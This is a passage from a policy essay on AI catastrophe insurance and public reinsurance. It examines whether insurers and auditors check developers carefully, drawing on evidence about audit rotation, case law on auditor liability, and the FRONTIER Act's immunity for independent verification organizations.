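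Trout also replies that even crude premiums can do some good. He thinks competition is pushing AI developers to release products too quickly, and premiums that rise with the scale of a company's operations discourage it from expanding as fast. But they would discourage a careful developer just as much as a careless one of the same size.

### When the government reinsures the inspectors' employers

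American crop insurance combines private inspection with public reinsurance, as an AI backstop might. Private companies sell policies to farmers and send adjusters to examine damaged fields and estimate the losses. The Department of Agriculture subsidizes the premiums and reinsures the companies. Companies can place the policies they consider riskiest in a fund that leaves them with at most about a fifth of the losses.

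If an adjuster approves $100,000 too much on one of those policies, the company pays about $20,000 of it and taxpayers pay the rest. The department also sets the premiums, so companies cannot compete on price. They compete through the agents who sell their policies and the service they give farmers, who are unlikely to complain about a generous adjuster.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2005 that companies had not done all the claim reviews the program required, and that the department was supervising them poorly. This fits the prediction that companies check claims poorly when they bear little of the loss, but does not prove it, because the report did not compare companies that kept different shares of the risk.

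The department has also used data to find farmers with unusual claims and asked local federal offices to inspect their fields during the growing season. It reported that these farmers' claims then fell. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because farmers picked after an unusually bad run of claims are likely to claim less afterward. The local offices carried out only about two-thirds of the inspections the department requested between 2001 and 2004.

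Crop adjusters have an easier task than AI inspectors in that they measure damage that has already happened, and a second adjuster can often return to the field. If private companies still skip required reviews, an AI scheme should not assume that its insurers will check developers carefully just because a contract requires it.

### Trout's conditions

Trout's 2025 article is the most detailed attempt to explain when insurers reduce harm. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), develops standards, audits and risk models for AI insurance, and would probably benefit from the laws he recommends. He says he completed the research before joining and that AIUC did not pay for it. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani also serves on the board of METR, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with Trout and Kvist.

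Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm when companies would otherwise take too little care. He thinks AI developers take too little care because they are racing for market share, cannot pay for the worst disasters, and share the benefits of safety research with rivals that did not fund it. Whether insurers correct this depends on how much effort they make, which he expects to be greatest when an insurer covers a few large customers for catastrophic losses, specializes in their industry and has little competition. He also argues that the law should make liability clear and strict, so that preventing harm is a better investment than hiring lawyers.

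Trout compares two insurance mandates to show how the details matter. Under the worse one, many companies must buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, and insurers may exclude catastrophes. Insurers would compete for customers and wait to learn the risks from claims. The largest developers would avoid outside insurers by using pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. An inspector appointed by a captive would in effect work for the developer, and any loss would stay within the developer's corporate group.

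Under the better mandate, only the few frontier developers would need insurance, and only for specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover. Insurers would need a high financial strength rating and could not exclude disasters such as biological weapons attacks or critical infrastructure failures. Trout would ban pure captives.

Trout expects ordinary insurers to stop offering cover somewhere above $500 million, so his plan needs a new institution. He prefers a mutual owned by the developers, which could borrow their engineers and return any surplus to them. If they don't form one, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint pool, much as ANI was formed. Trout thinks the pool would charge more and probably do less to prevent losses.

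Even with Trout's $2 billion minimum, the inspection in the illustrative scheme would cost the insurer $5 million and save it only $4 million. But a mutual has another reason to inspect, because a disaster at one developer could turn customers and regulators against all of them. If the other four developers would lose $500 million of business in total, the members' combined stake would reach $2.5 billion, and the inspection would break even. Trout thinks the damage could be much larger, since the Three Mile Island accident held back the whole nuclear industry.

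The developers would own the body that inspects them, though. Trout argues that no single member could control the board. That would protect the mutual from one reckless developer, but not from all the members agreeing on lenient inspections. They would have some reason to agree, because every member would benefit from easy access to the state's coverage. With a $2 billion attachment point, the state would pay $18 billion of a $20 billion disaster.

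Refusing cover would be difficult too. Trout notes that American antitrust law would not let the mutual exclude developers arbitrarily. If the law required insurance and nobody else sold it, a refusal would shut a developer down, and its competitors would have helped make that decision. The excluded company would sue. Independent staff applying a public standard would be in a stronger position to refuse a developer than a board of its rivals.

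### The doubts of Abraham and Schwarcz

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that people expect too much of insurers. In their view, most of what insurers do about moral hazard, such as inspecting customers or making them pay part of each loss, only reduces the extra risk that insurance itself creates. A driver who becomes careless after buying insurance, then a little more careful after the insurer installs a tracking device, may be no safer than before buying the insurance.

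This is a serious objection to making developers buy insurance instead of regulating them. It matters less if the state has already decided to offer a backstop, because the backstop will create moral hazard whether or not insurers inspect anyone, and an inspection that removes half of that hazard is still worth having. But the state could not count that reduction as proof that the whole scheme had made AI safer.

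They also doubt that competing insurers will spend much on preventing losses. If one insurer pays for a better way to test AI models, a rival can copy the test and offer the same developers a lower premium. Trout's single specialized insurer would avoid this problem, and he reports that even skeptics accept that specialized insurers can reduce losses.

Trout acknowledges that a monopoly insurer could also have a reason to keep standards low. If the law makes developers liable only for negligence, courts will judge each one largely by what others in the industry do, so an insurer covering all of them could limit its claims by keeping normal practice lax. It would push the worst developer up to the normal level but have less reason to raise that level. This is partly why Trout prefers strict liability, under which developers would pay for the harm they caused even if they had followed normal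 practice.

The best evidence against the skeptics may come from underground fuel tanks. In 2011, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White reported that Michigan reduced leaks by more than 20% when it closed a public fund that paid to clean them up, so that owners had to rely on private insurance. Private insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, and owners responded by closing or replacing them.

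The study compares private insurance with a public fund that did little to reward safety, so it does not show that insured owners were more careful than owners with no cover. The comparison is still useful to a government designing a backstop, because a badly priced backstop would resemble the public fund. But the improvement came from prices, which insurers could base on simple facts such as a tank's age. Nobody has found a sign that an AI model is dangerous that is as reliable and easy to check.

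Other studies that Trout reviews suggest that the effect of insurance depends on the type of loss. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies pollute more, while insurance against rare disasters such as oil spills seemed to reduce harm. That is encouraging for AI catastrophe cover, as long as the insurer bears enough of the loss to have an incentive to prevent it.

### If the public reinsurer appointed the inspectors

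The state, as reinsurer, could avoid the problem of the insurer's small share by choosing the inspectors itself. It pays $19 billion of a $20 billion disaster, so the $5 million inspection would save it $38 million a year. The second inspection, which even an insurer with a 15% share would refuse to buy, would save it another $19 million. A public reinsurer also has no competitors that could take its customers.

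The direct indemnity that Trout (2024) proposed would involve no insurers, so the government could set the premium, appoint the inspector and refuse cover without anyone else's cooperation.

The officials who made these decisions would not keep the $38 million, however. Canceling the $5 million inspection for all five developers would save $25 million in this year's budget but add $190 million to the state's expected losses. The cut would have only about a 1% chance of causing an extra disaster that year, so a minister who needed the money would probably get away with it.

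Public insurers have a mixed record. Trout expects the least safety benefit from national compensation funds such as the one for American oil spills, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax per barrel that is the same for careful and careless companies. In most Swiss cantons, however, a public monopoly insures buildings against fire, and Trout cites a study of Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. A public insurer can therefore do this work well if it has the duty and the budget to prevent losses as well as pay for them.

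Having the public reinsurer buy the inspection would also be much cheaper than giving private insurers a large enough share of the loss to buy it themselves. The inspection costs $5 million, while privately insuring 15% of the loss above $1 billion, at a premium of 6% of the amount covered, would cost each developer an extra $171 million a year, if any insurer would sell the coverage. A larger private share might have other benefits, such as giving insurers a reason to report what they know about a developer.

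The reinsurer could appoint the inspector but give the insurer the full report, and either could refuse to cover the developer. An insurer that stood to lose $1 billion would sometimes object to a developer that officials wanted to approve for political reasons. If the insurer wanted to accept a developer that had failed the inspection, the reinsurer's refusal would keep public money out of the deal.

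## Requiring developers to change auditors

An auditor that examines the same developer every year may become lenient, whoever appointed it. It gets to know the staff, trusts their explanations and repeats last year's tests. Regulators of financial audits have responded by making companies change auditors at fixed intervals. Studies disagree about whether this improves audits, and an AI scheme with only four licensed auditors could run out of replacements.

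### What a rule can require

Under firm rotation, an audit firm must give up a client after a set number of years and stay away for a cooling-off period. Rotation of the lead auditor replaces only the person in charge, so the firm keeps the client. Compulsory re-tendering makes the company invite competing bids, but its existing auditor can win again.

The European Union (EU) adopted rules in 2014 that combine all of these for banks, insurers and listed companies. As de Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld explain in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (2020), an audit firm may normally serve a company for ten years and must then stay away for four. Member states may allow 20 years if the company puts the contract out to tender, or 24 if it hires a second firm to share the audit. After seven years, the lead auditor must step aside for at least three. According to the legal text in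 Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, other senior staff must also rotate, but one by one so that the whole team does not leave at once.

### How an end date changes the incentives

When the relationship has a fixed end date, F, the future fees in the inequality for leniency, shrinks each year. Suppose a developer in the illustrative scheme can drop its auditor after any year, and the law ends the relationship after three years. As before, leniency raises the auditor's chance of keeping the client by 50 percentage points, and the auditor's expected loss from a false pass is $1 million.

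| When the auditor reports | Fees still to come | Expected gain from leniency | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | $4 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| End of year 2 | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| End of year 3 | None | None | $1 million |

The auditor still gains from leniency in the first year and breaks even in the second. If the law also stopped the developer from dismissing its auditor early, the auditor would never gain from leniency. Re-tendering does not remove the gain, because the old firm can hope to win the next contract.

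Firm rotation can also make a false pass easier to discover, because a competitor will eventually take over the audits. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2013), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, quote the American audit regulator's example that Arthur Andersen would have had a very different relationship with Enron in 1996 if it had known that a rival was coming in 1997. If successors exposed false passes as often as back-checks do, rotation would deter leniency just as well.

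But the new auditor has reasons not to reopen a verdict the developer liked. It wants to please its new client, and it may expect the first firm to return one day and review its work in turn. It can also check only what the first firm recorded. The EU makes the outgoing auditor prepare a hand-over file, whereas Illinois lets an AI developer restrict its auditor's notes and forbid copying. A backstop's administrator could keep the hand-over file and release it once the new auditor had formed its own initial view of the risks.

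Rotation also makes auditors compete for new clients more often. In the illustrative scheme, five contracts worth $6 million each would change hands every three years. An auditor would be certain to lose its present client, but if a reputation for leniency raised its chance of winning each of the other four contracts by ten percentage points, that reputation would be worth $2.4 million in expected revenue. Gujarat's old three-year limit did not keep auditors honest, and plants there still chose their next auditor.

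A departing firm might also hope to sell the developer advice during its cooling-off period, so a ban on consulting should last at least that long. Having a state office assign auditors already removes most of these temptations, so rotation then mainly helps prevent friendships and stale habits.

### Italy's long experience

Italy passed a rotation law in 1975 and applied it to all listed companies from the mid-1980s. Until 2006, a company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice. If the hope of renewal makes auditors lenient, they should have been strictest in their third term, when the company could no longer reappoint them.

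Cameran and colleagues tested this using 1,184 yearly observations of 171 companies between 1985 and 2004. They compared each company's working capital (roughly, its stock and unpaid customer bills minus what it owed suppliers) with the level its sales would predict. Like the discretionary accruals in the Korean studies, an unexplained excess can suggest manipulation. On average, the excess was lower by 1.2% of sales in an auditor's last three years than in its first three.

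That fits the theory, but the reason could also be that an auditor knows the client better in its eighth year than in its second. In a simple comparison, the first and second terms did not differ significantly, which slightly favors the incentive explanation, since learning should have helped in the second term too. Other Italian figures suggest that inexperience matters. Of the disciplinary measures that the stock market regulator took against individual auditors, 58% concerned the first three years with a client, while those years made up only 39% of the observations in the 2013 study. The two figures cover somewhat different groups, however.

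*Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues) reached the opposite conclusion using evidence from Italy. New auditors initially charged 16% less and worked 17% more hours, but later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. Companies' reported earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than later. *Auditor tenure and auditor change* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2009) also found that forced changes tended to reduce audit quality, while voluntary changes tended to improve it.

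These studies largely agree that audits were better in the later years of an auditor's term. They disagree about whether this was because the approaching end date made auditors stricter or because rotation kept replacing experienced auditors with inexperienced ones. Both explanations could be true. Because every listed company in Italy had to rotate auditors, the researchers could not compare them with similar Italian companies that were free to keep theirs.

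From 2006 Italy also required lead auditors to step aside after six years, while their firms could stay for nine. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) separated the two effects using 1,100 yearly observations from 2006 to 2012, including 76 changes of firm and 74 changes of lead auditor alone. It measured audit quality by how far accruals and revenue differed from what a company's finances would predict. A new lead auditor reduced these gaps by 26% to 36%, and changing the firm as well brought no further improvement.

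One explanation is that a new firm knows little about the client, which cancels out the benefit of its independence. Another, from Horton and colleagues, is that rotating lead auditors works well only because an outside firm will eventually inspect their work. A colleague who takes over has little reason to expose an old mistake, since it would embarrass their firm. This cannot be settled from the data, because Italy had no period when only lead auditors rotated.

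The United States has had that arrangement for years, and the evidence there is less favorable. Horton and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found no evidence that changing lead auditors improved American audits. According to CPA Practice Advisor, Zvi Singer and Jing Zhang concluded that long relationships with an audit firm still harm audit quality despite the American rule. But several older American studies associated long relationships with better accounts, so it is unclear whether these relationships were harmful before the rule.

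### Europe since 2014

If a new auditor takes a fresh look, it should focus on different problems from its predecessor. European auditors must now list "key audit matters", the issues that most needed their attention. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, compared these lists from year to year at 1,542 companies in 29 countries.

| | No change | New lead auditor | New firm |
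|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly observations, 2018–2022 | 4,459 | 1,089 | 555 |
| Share of listed matters that were new | 19% | 22% | 37% |
| Average number of old matters dropped | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.12 |

A new firm nearly doubled the share of new matters, while a new lead auditor barely changed it. Federsel and the Italian study measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the Italian finding that only the lead auditor mattered. Federsel shows that new firms focused on different issues, but not that they found more errors. They also dropped more of their predecessors' concerns, and the total number of matters hardly rose. In an AI audit, a new firm might notice a security weakness but stop watching a troublesome safeguard.

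A new auditor is not necessarily more skeptical either. In a laboratory game described by IFAC, the international accountants' federation, players acting as auditors chose between cheap and costly audits, and players acting as managers decided how aggressively to report. A skeptical mindset improved audits, but the benefit disappeared and even reversed when auditors rotated, according to The CFO's *Mandatory audit rotation big threat to scepticism, say academics*. The game used neutral terms instead of words like "auditor", so it tested incentives without professional norms.

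Dutch companies began changing auditors early because they expected a stricter national law, which never took effect. De Jong and colleagues found that 74 of 114 listed companies changed audit firms between 2012 and 2016. Of the seven possible signs of a strict or independent auditor they examined, such as a late annual report or a refusal to approve the accounts without reservations, six had no statistical link to whether a company changed firms.

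The seventh sign, a profit warning or a write-down of assets, was less common in an auditor's last year, the opposite of what the Italian theory predicts. But companies issue profit warnings for many reasons unrelated to auditors. The researchers also made 21 comparisons, seven signs across three kinds of year, so one could easily have stood out by chance.

In a survey by the same researchers, 57% of respondents thought that first-year audits carried a higher risk of deficiencies and 18% disagreed, but two-thirds supported a limit on how long an audit firm could serve. The survey recorded opinions, many of them from auditors, and did not measure actual errors. The researchers also found that the largest companies paid new auditors an average of 9.4% less than their previous ones, apparently because audit firms wanted prestigious clients. This is another reason to fix the audit fee, since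 a new auditor might otherwise be paid less while it is still getting to know the developer.

### Spain and the United States

Spain's 1988 audit law limited firms to nine years with a client, but legislators repealed the limit in 1995, two years before it could have forced any company to change auditors, as Carrera, Gómez-Aguilar and colleagues show in *Mandatory audit firm rotation in Spain*. Opponents of firm rotation have nevertheless often cited Spain as a country that tried it and gave up. In 2002 the head of the American accountants' institute told a House committee that Spain had dropped the rule after determining that it did not achieve its goals. At the time, Spanish politicians were considering whether to bring it back.

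One later study compared Spanish audits before and after the repeal and found no significant change in quality. At most, this suggests that a distant end date did not make auditors stricter. The result is not evidence of what would have happened when new firms took over.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, asked for comments on firm rotation in August 2011. In *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation* (2011), its chairman, James Doty, presented rotation as a way to counter the conflict of interest that arises when clients pay their auditors. The House of Representatives voted against requiring rotation in July 2013, and the PCAOB abandoned the idea in early 2014 under political pressure, as Horton and colleagues recount. The United States kept its five-year limit for lead auditors. Neither country's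 retreat is good evidence about whether firm rotation works, because neither ever forced companies to change audit firms.

### How many auditors rotation needs

Suppose N firms are eligible to audit a developer, each serves a term of T years, and a departing firm must stay away for C years. The other N − 1 firms can each serve one term before the developer needs the first firm again. The developer can therefore always find an auditor only if

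(N − 1) × T ≥ C

Under the EU's standard ten-year term and four-year cooling-off period, a developer could alternate between two audit firms, because each would finish its cooling-off period during the other's term. If terms were shorter than four years, the developer would need at least three firms.

| Eligible firms | Longest cooling-off, one-year terms | Three-year terms | Five-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|
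| 4 | 3 years | 9 years | 15 years |
| 3 | 2 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |

If consulting work or shareholdings disqualify two of the illustrative scheme's four auditors, the developer would have to alternate between the other two. With three-year terms, the cooling-off period could then be at most three years. The developer would have no choice of auditor at each change, so a lenient firm could not win extra terms. But each firm would know that it would return and that the other would soon review its work.

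The developer could also shrink the pool on purpose by buying advice from the stricter of the two firms. This would disqualify that firm and leave only one, making rotation impossible. De Jong and colleagues note that buying other services from the four biggest accounting firms already narrows large companies' choice of auditor among them. An AI scheme could prevent this by forbidding licensed auditors to sell consulting to any covered developer. Its designers should not count on rotation to attract new firms, since *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* estimates that the EU rule did little or nothing to reduce the dominance of the largest ones.

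The formula also assumes that the next firm has free staff. Suppose only firms Y and Z may audit developers A, B and C, and each firm has enough staff for two developers. Y audits A and B, while Z audits C. When A's term ends, Z takes it. When B's term ends, Y must leave and Z is full, so B has no auditor even though the formula holds. The office could solve this by making B and C swap auditors on the same day. But if it made every developer change at once, all the auditors would be new to their clients.

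### Terms when models change within months

A three-year term might cover a dozen model releases. An auditor's knowledge of one model soon goes out of date, so changing firms loses less of that knowledge than it would in accounting. Knowledge of the company lasts longer, such as who can override a safeguard and where staff keep the test records. Friendships also last, and an auditor who works beside a developer's staff every day may form them within months. Years are therefore a reasonable unit for limiting familiarity, but the number of completed audits better measures how much an auditor has learned.

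Suppose an honest auditor passes 30% of unsafe developers in its first two audits of a client and 20% afterward. With two audits a year, the average is 30% for one-year terms, about 23% for three-year terms and 22% for five-year terms. To be worthwhile, a three-year limit would have to reduce the rate of dishonest passes by more than about three percentage points, and a one-year limit by more than ten. Changing firms with every model would be no better than a one-year limit. A developer could also time its riskiest release for the first weeks of a new auditor's term, so the outgoing firm should finish any audit it has started.

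Rotating only the lead auditors would avoid most of this loss. The same formula applies to people, so a firm with two qualified leads could give each a three-year term and a three-year break. But the firm would still want to keep its client, and the European evidence suggests that a new lead asks few new questions. Rotating leads still seems a sensible minimum for a scheme with too few firms to rotate.

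Alternatively, the office could divide the audit into model testing, security and internal records, and move one part to a different firm each year. Each firm would keep its part for three years, so most of the audit would stay with people who knew the company. Each part could also go to a firm that specializes in it. But nobody might check how the parts affect each other, for example when a safeguard passes its tests but too many employees can switch it off. One firm would therefore need to be responsible for the whole audit.

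Two firms could also audit each developer at once, with staggered terms. This would require a larger pool of eligible firms and, if both did full audits, roughly double the yearly cost. If one firm is replaced halfway through the other's term, the longest cooling-off period is (N − 2) × T ÷ 2, where N is the number of eligible firms and T is the term length. With four-year terms, four eligible firms could each take four years off, but two could take no time off.

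A single overlapping audit at each handover would be cheaper and would work even with only two firms. It would add about $1.7 million a year for five developers on three-year terms. The new firm would learn about the developer while the old one was still responsible for the verdict, and each would send its own report to the administrator. Any disagreement would prompt a check of the old firm's work before it left. This looks like the most promising option for a pool of four firms, but it requires two qualified teams for the same developer for several months.

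## Making auditors liable for negligent approval

A scheme could also require auditors to compensate the state or the victims after a false pass. This would raise the auditor's loss if someone exposes the false pass (L in the inequality for leniency). But a large award would bankrupt any small auditor, and the main federal bill would block nearly all such claims.

Most claims would be for negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonably competent professional would take. The person suing must show that the auditor owed them a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused a loss the law compensates. A wrong verdict alone does not prove negligence, because even a careful auditor can reach one.

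An auditor always owes a duty of care to the client that hires it. If a state office assigns and pays the auditor under a contract, the state is the client and can sue under that contract. If the developer hires the auditor, the state is outside the contract, and courts have disagreed for about a century about when outsiders can sue.

### When outsiders can sue

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet that put the net worth of Fred Stern & Co., a New York rubber importer, at about $1.07 million. The company was actually insolvent. An employee had written $706,843 of invented sales into the ledger by hand. The auditors included the figure, apparently without looking at the 17 invoices behind it, which were visibly irregular. The lender Ultramares relied on the certificate and lost money when Stern went bankrupt, and a jury awarded it $187,576.

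In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court accepted that the audit was negligent but overturned the award. Touche had given its client, Stern, 32 certified copies of the balance sheet without knowing who would see them. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that if every reader could sue, one mistake would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class."

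Cardozo contrasted this with an earlier case in which a seller of beans hired public weighers and asked them to send a copy of their certificate to the buyer. The certified weight was wrong, the buyer overpaid, and the weighers had to compensate him because informing the buyer was the purpose of the job. A reinsurance scheme that requires an audit to decide on cover is much more like the bean buyer than Ultramares.

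New York courts have since required some conduct that links the auditor directly to the outsider. *Economic Harm*, a chapter of a law casebook, describes two lenders that failed this test. One had received a copy of the accounts from the accountant at the client's request, and the other had telephoned the auditor about the audit before lending. A reinsurance scheme should therefore do more than collect a copy of the audit report. It could make each auditor sign an agreement accepting that the scheme will rely on the report.

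Almost half of American states follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under this section, a professional who carelessly supplies false information is liable for financial loss to the person or limited group of people the information was meant to guide. The auditor need not know their names, but the loss must come from the transaction the auditor expected to influence or a very similar one.

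The Massachusetts ruling reprinted in *Economic Harm* shows the limit of this rule. Nycal paid $16 million in cash and $18 million in its own shares for a stake in Gulf Resources, which later went bankrupt. KPMG had audited Gulf but learned of the purchase only a few days before it closed, so it owed Nycal no duty. The judges added that an auditor could not escape liability by deliberately avoiding finding out who would use its report.

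A reinsurance scheme would be in a far better position than Nycal. The closest precedent is *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court* (1998), in which California's insurance commissioner sued an auditor. Arthur Andersen argued that it owed the commissioner no duty, relying on *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), the ruling that had brought section 552 into California law. Both the trial court and the appeals court let the claim proceed. For a state official, relying on an audit to supervise an insurer is much like relying on one to insure a developer.

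The size of the cover could still lead to disputes over liability. One question in the casebook is whether an auditor who expected its report to support a $50,000 loan would be liable for a $250,000 one. If Congress raised the backstop's limit after an audit, the auditor could object that it had never agreed to a risk that large.

Under English law, an auditor's liability to those who rely on its audit depends heavily on the audit's purpose. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), Caparo had taken over the company Fidelity, partly in reliance on accounts audited by Touche Ross, and claimed that the audit was negligent. The House of Lords held that the auditor was liable only if it had given its statement to a known recipient for a specific purpose that it knew about. The law required Fidelity's audit so that shareholders could exercise their rights together at general meetings, but Caparo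 had used it to decide whether to buy shares.

*Caparo* would matter if a scheme accepted audits that another law already requires of developers, in order to save money. The Illinois audit, for example, checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The auditor could argue that it never undertook to advise anyone on a $19 billion guarantee.

| Rule | Scheme that commissioned or required the report | Scheme that borrows a report made for another purpose | Members of the public who lose only money |
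|---|---|---|---|
| *Ultramares*, as New York now applies it | Duty likely if the auditor dealt with the scheme directly | Duty unlikely | No duty |
| Section 552 | Duty | Duty only if the auditor knew of this use when it reported | Probably no duty |
| *Caparo* | Duty | Duty unlikely | Probably no duty |

Section 552 has an exception for people under a public duty to give information, who owe care to everyone the duty is meant to protect. A legislature could use similar wording to extend an AI auditor's duty to the public. Without such a law, a business that lost money in an AI disaster would probably have no claim, because it had not relied on the audit in a transaction.

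### Injured members of the public

Courts protect people from physical injury more readily than from financial loss. Under Section 311 of the same Restatement, a person who negligently gives false information is liable for physical harm to third parties if someone reasonably acts on the information and puts them in danger.

In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), the Supreme Court of California applied this rule to letters of recommendation. Four school districts had praised a former employee without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct against him. Another district hired him, and a 13-year-old student said he then assaulted her. The court let her sue the four districts even though she had never seen the letters. It treated unreserved praise as a misleading half-truth, but said the districts could have avoided liability by declining to comment on his character.

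An unqualified pass for an unsafe AI developer looks similar. An auditor could protect itself by stating clearly what it did not examine, which would also help the scheme's administrator.

English courts make a similar distinction. In 1995 the House of Lords held that a ship classification society, whose surveyor had let a damaged ship sail, owed no duty to the owners of the cargo that sank with it. Three years later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly did owe a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed.

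Injured people would still have to prove that the false pass caused their injuries. Granting cover does not itself injure anyone, so they would need to show that failing the audit would have made the developer fix the fault or withhold the model. That would be much easier to show if the law barred uninsured developers from operating. The state could prove causation more simply, because it would have had no obligation to pay without the pass. The auditor might respond that the government would have compensated the victims anyway.

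### Certificates that are knowingly or recklessly false

*Ultramares* protected accountants only from outsiders' claims for honest mistakes. Cardozo said they could still be liable for fraud, which includes claiming knowledge they do not have. Touche had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books. A jury could find fraud if the firm had never checked, even if its auditors believed what they wrote, so the court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim.

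The False Claims Act gives the American government a stronger claim of this kind. Anyone who knowingly causes a false claim for federal money, or makes a false record that matters to one, can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, but not ordinary negligence. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, which would give audit staff a reason to report their firm.

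The government has used the act against an auditor whose work was much like an eligibility audit. Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, a mortgage lender, had to submit audited accounts every year to keep making loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. It collapsed in 2009 after a large fraud. The Justice Department alleged that its auditor, Deloitte, had knowingly departed from auditing standards and so let the lender stay in the program. Deloitte settled for $149.5 million in 2018, without a finding that it was liable.

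For an AI backstop, the act would normally matter only after a disaster led someone to claim the reinsurance money. But if the government paid auditors from a public fund, an auditor that billed for tests it never ran would be making a false claim as soon as it sent the bill. On a $1 million audit, triple damages could reach $3 million. That is far less than the cost of a disaster, but a back-check could expose the false bill within months.

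### Hindsight and unclear standards

After a disaster, almost any warning the auditor dismissed will look obvious. Cardozo noted that "the wisdom that is born after the event" can create suspicion where old acquaintance had quieted doubt. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, people judged a city's decision about whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who judged the risk beforehand thought the city should pay. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent.

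Courts judging with hindsight could be too harsh on careful auditors, and the lack of settled standards could let careless ones escape liability. A judge usually decides whether an accountant was negligent by comparing the audit with detailed professional rules. AI auditors have few such rules, and expert witnesses might disagree about whether a competent auditor would have run a particular test. The scheme could make the rules clearer by listing the minimum work for an AAL-2 audit, but an auditor could then complete the list and ignore an obvious danger outside it.

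As with back-checks, factual claims are easier to judge than opinions. A court can establish whether an auditor looked at the access records it claimed to have checked, just as the New York judges could ask whether anyone had opened Stern's invoices.

The litigation over PIP breast implants shows how long these arguments can last. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Up to 400,000 women worldwide received its implants. European law required a private certifier to approve PIP's quality system, and PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV announced its visits beforehand, and PIP hid the industrial gel before the inspectors arrived.

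French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP soon went bankrupt. Many women then sued TÜV, which could afford to pay. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read business records, but had to investigate if evidence suggested a product might not meet the rules. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed Schmitt's claim, though in 2020 it accepted in another PIP case that a careless certifier could be liable to patients.

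French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, an appeal court overturned the ruling in 2015, and France's highest civil court revived the case in 2018. In 2021 a Paris appeal court held that TÜV had been negligent. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 20,000 women €3,000 each, or €60 million in total, while experts assessed their injuries.

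The size of the penalty was still unclear after more than a decade, so the threat of it could have given certifiers little guidance. The EU dealt with the weakness more directly by requiring surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. An AI scheme could likewise require auditors from the start to make unannounced checks and compare a developer's claims with its original records.

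### The FRONTIER Act's immunity clause

The July text of the U.S. House bill would remove most of these claims. An IVO that held a license when it assessed a model would be immune from all claims for loss resulting from the model's catastrophic risks. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. In the illustrative scheme, the immunity would therefore begin roughly where the state starts to pay.

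The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The victim must prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence," a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases. Under the U.S. Code definition that the bill adopts, the person must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that the act had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. An IVO that approved a dangerous model to keep a client might argue that it wanted the fee and had no wrongful purpose.

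An IVO that followed the bill's rules and all official guidance could not be guilty of willful misconduct. Victims also could not demand the IVO's internal documents until a judge had a chance to dismiss the case, even though those documents might contain the only evidence of its intentions.

The exception does not cover financial losses. A hospital chain that lost $2 billion in an AI-driven cyberattack could not recover it even from an IVO that had lied. Read literally, the clause would also stop the government from recovering reinsurance payments. It is unclear whether a court would let the government use the False Claims Act despite the clause, so a law creating a backstop would need to settle this.

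The clause closely follows the U.S. Code's *42 USC 247d6d*, which gives immunity to companies that make or supply vaccines and other products in a public health emergency. But Congress paired that immunity with a federal fund for people seriously injured by the products. The FRONTIER Act has no such fund. A public backstop could provide one, which would make the Act's immunity easier to justify to victims.

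The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) covers the bill's ban on misrepresentation by IVOs but omits the immunity. The idea predates July, since Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* noted a liability shield in the June discussion draft. The immunity applies only to IVOs, so the compliance auditors the bill also requires would face ordinary liability law, although their work is less demanding.

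### The case for protecting auditors

Brundage and colleagues explain why lawmakers might want to give auditors some protection from liability. Auditors usually have far less money than developers or insurers, and a damages award could be out of proportion to both their fees and their share of the blame. Because of that risk, they might sensibly refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, which most need outside examination.

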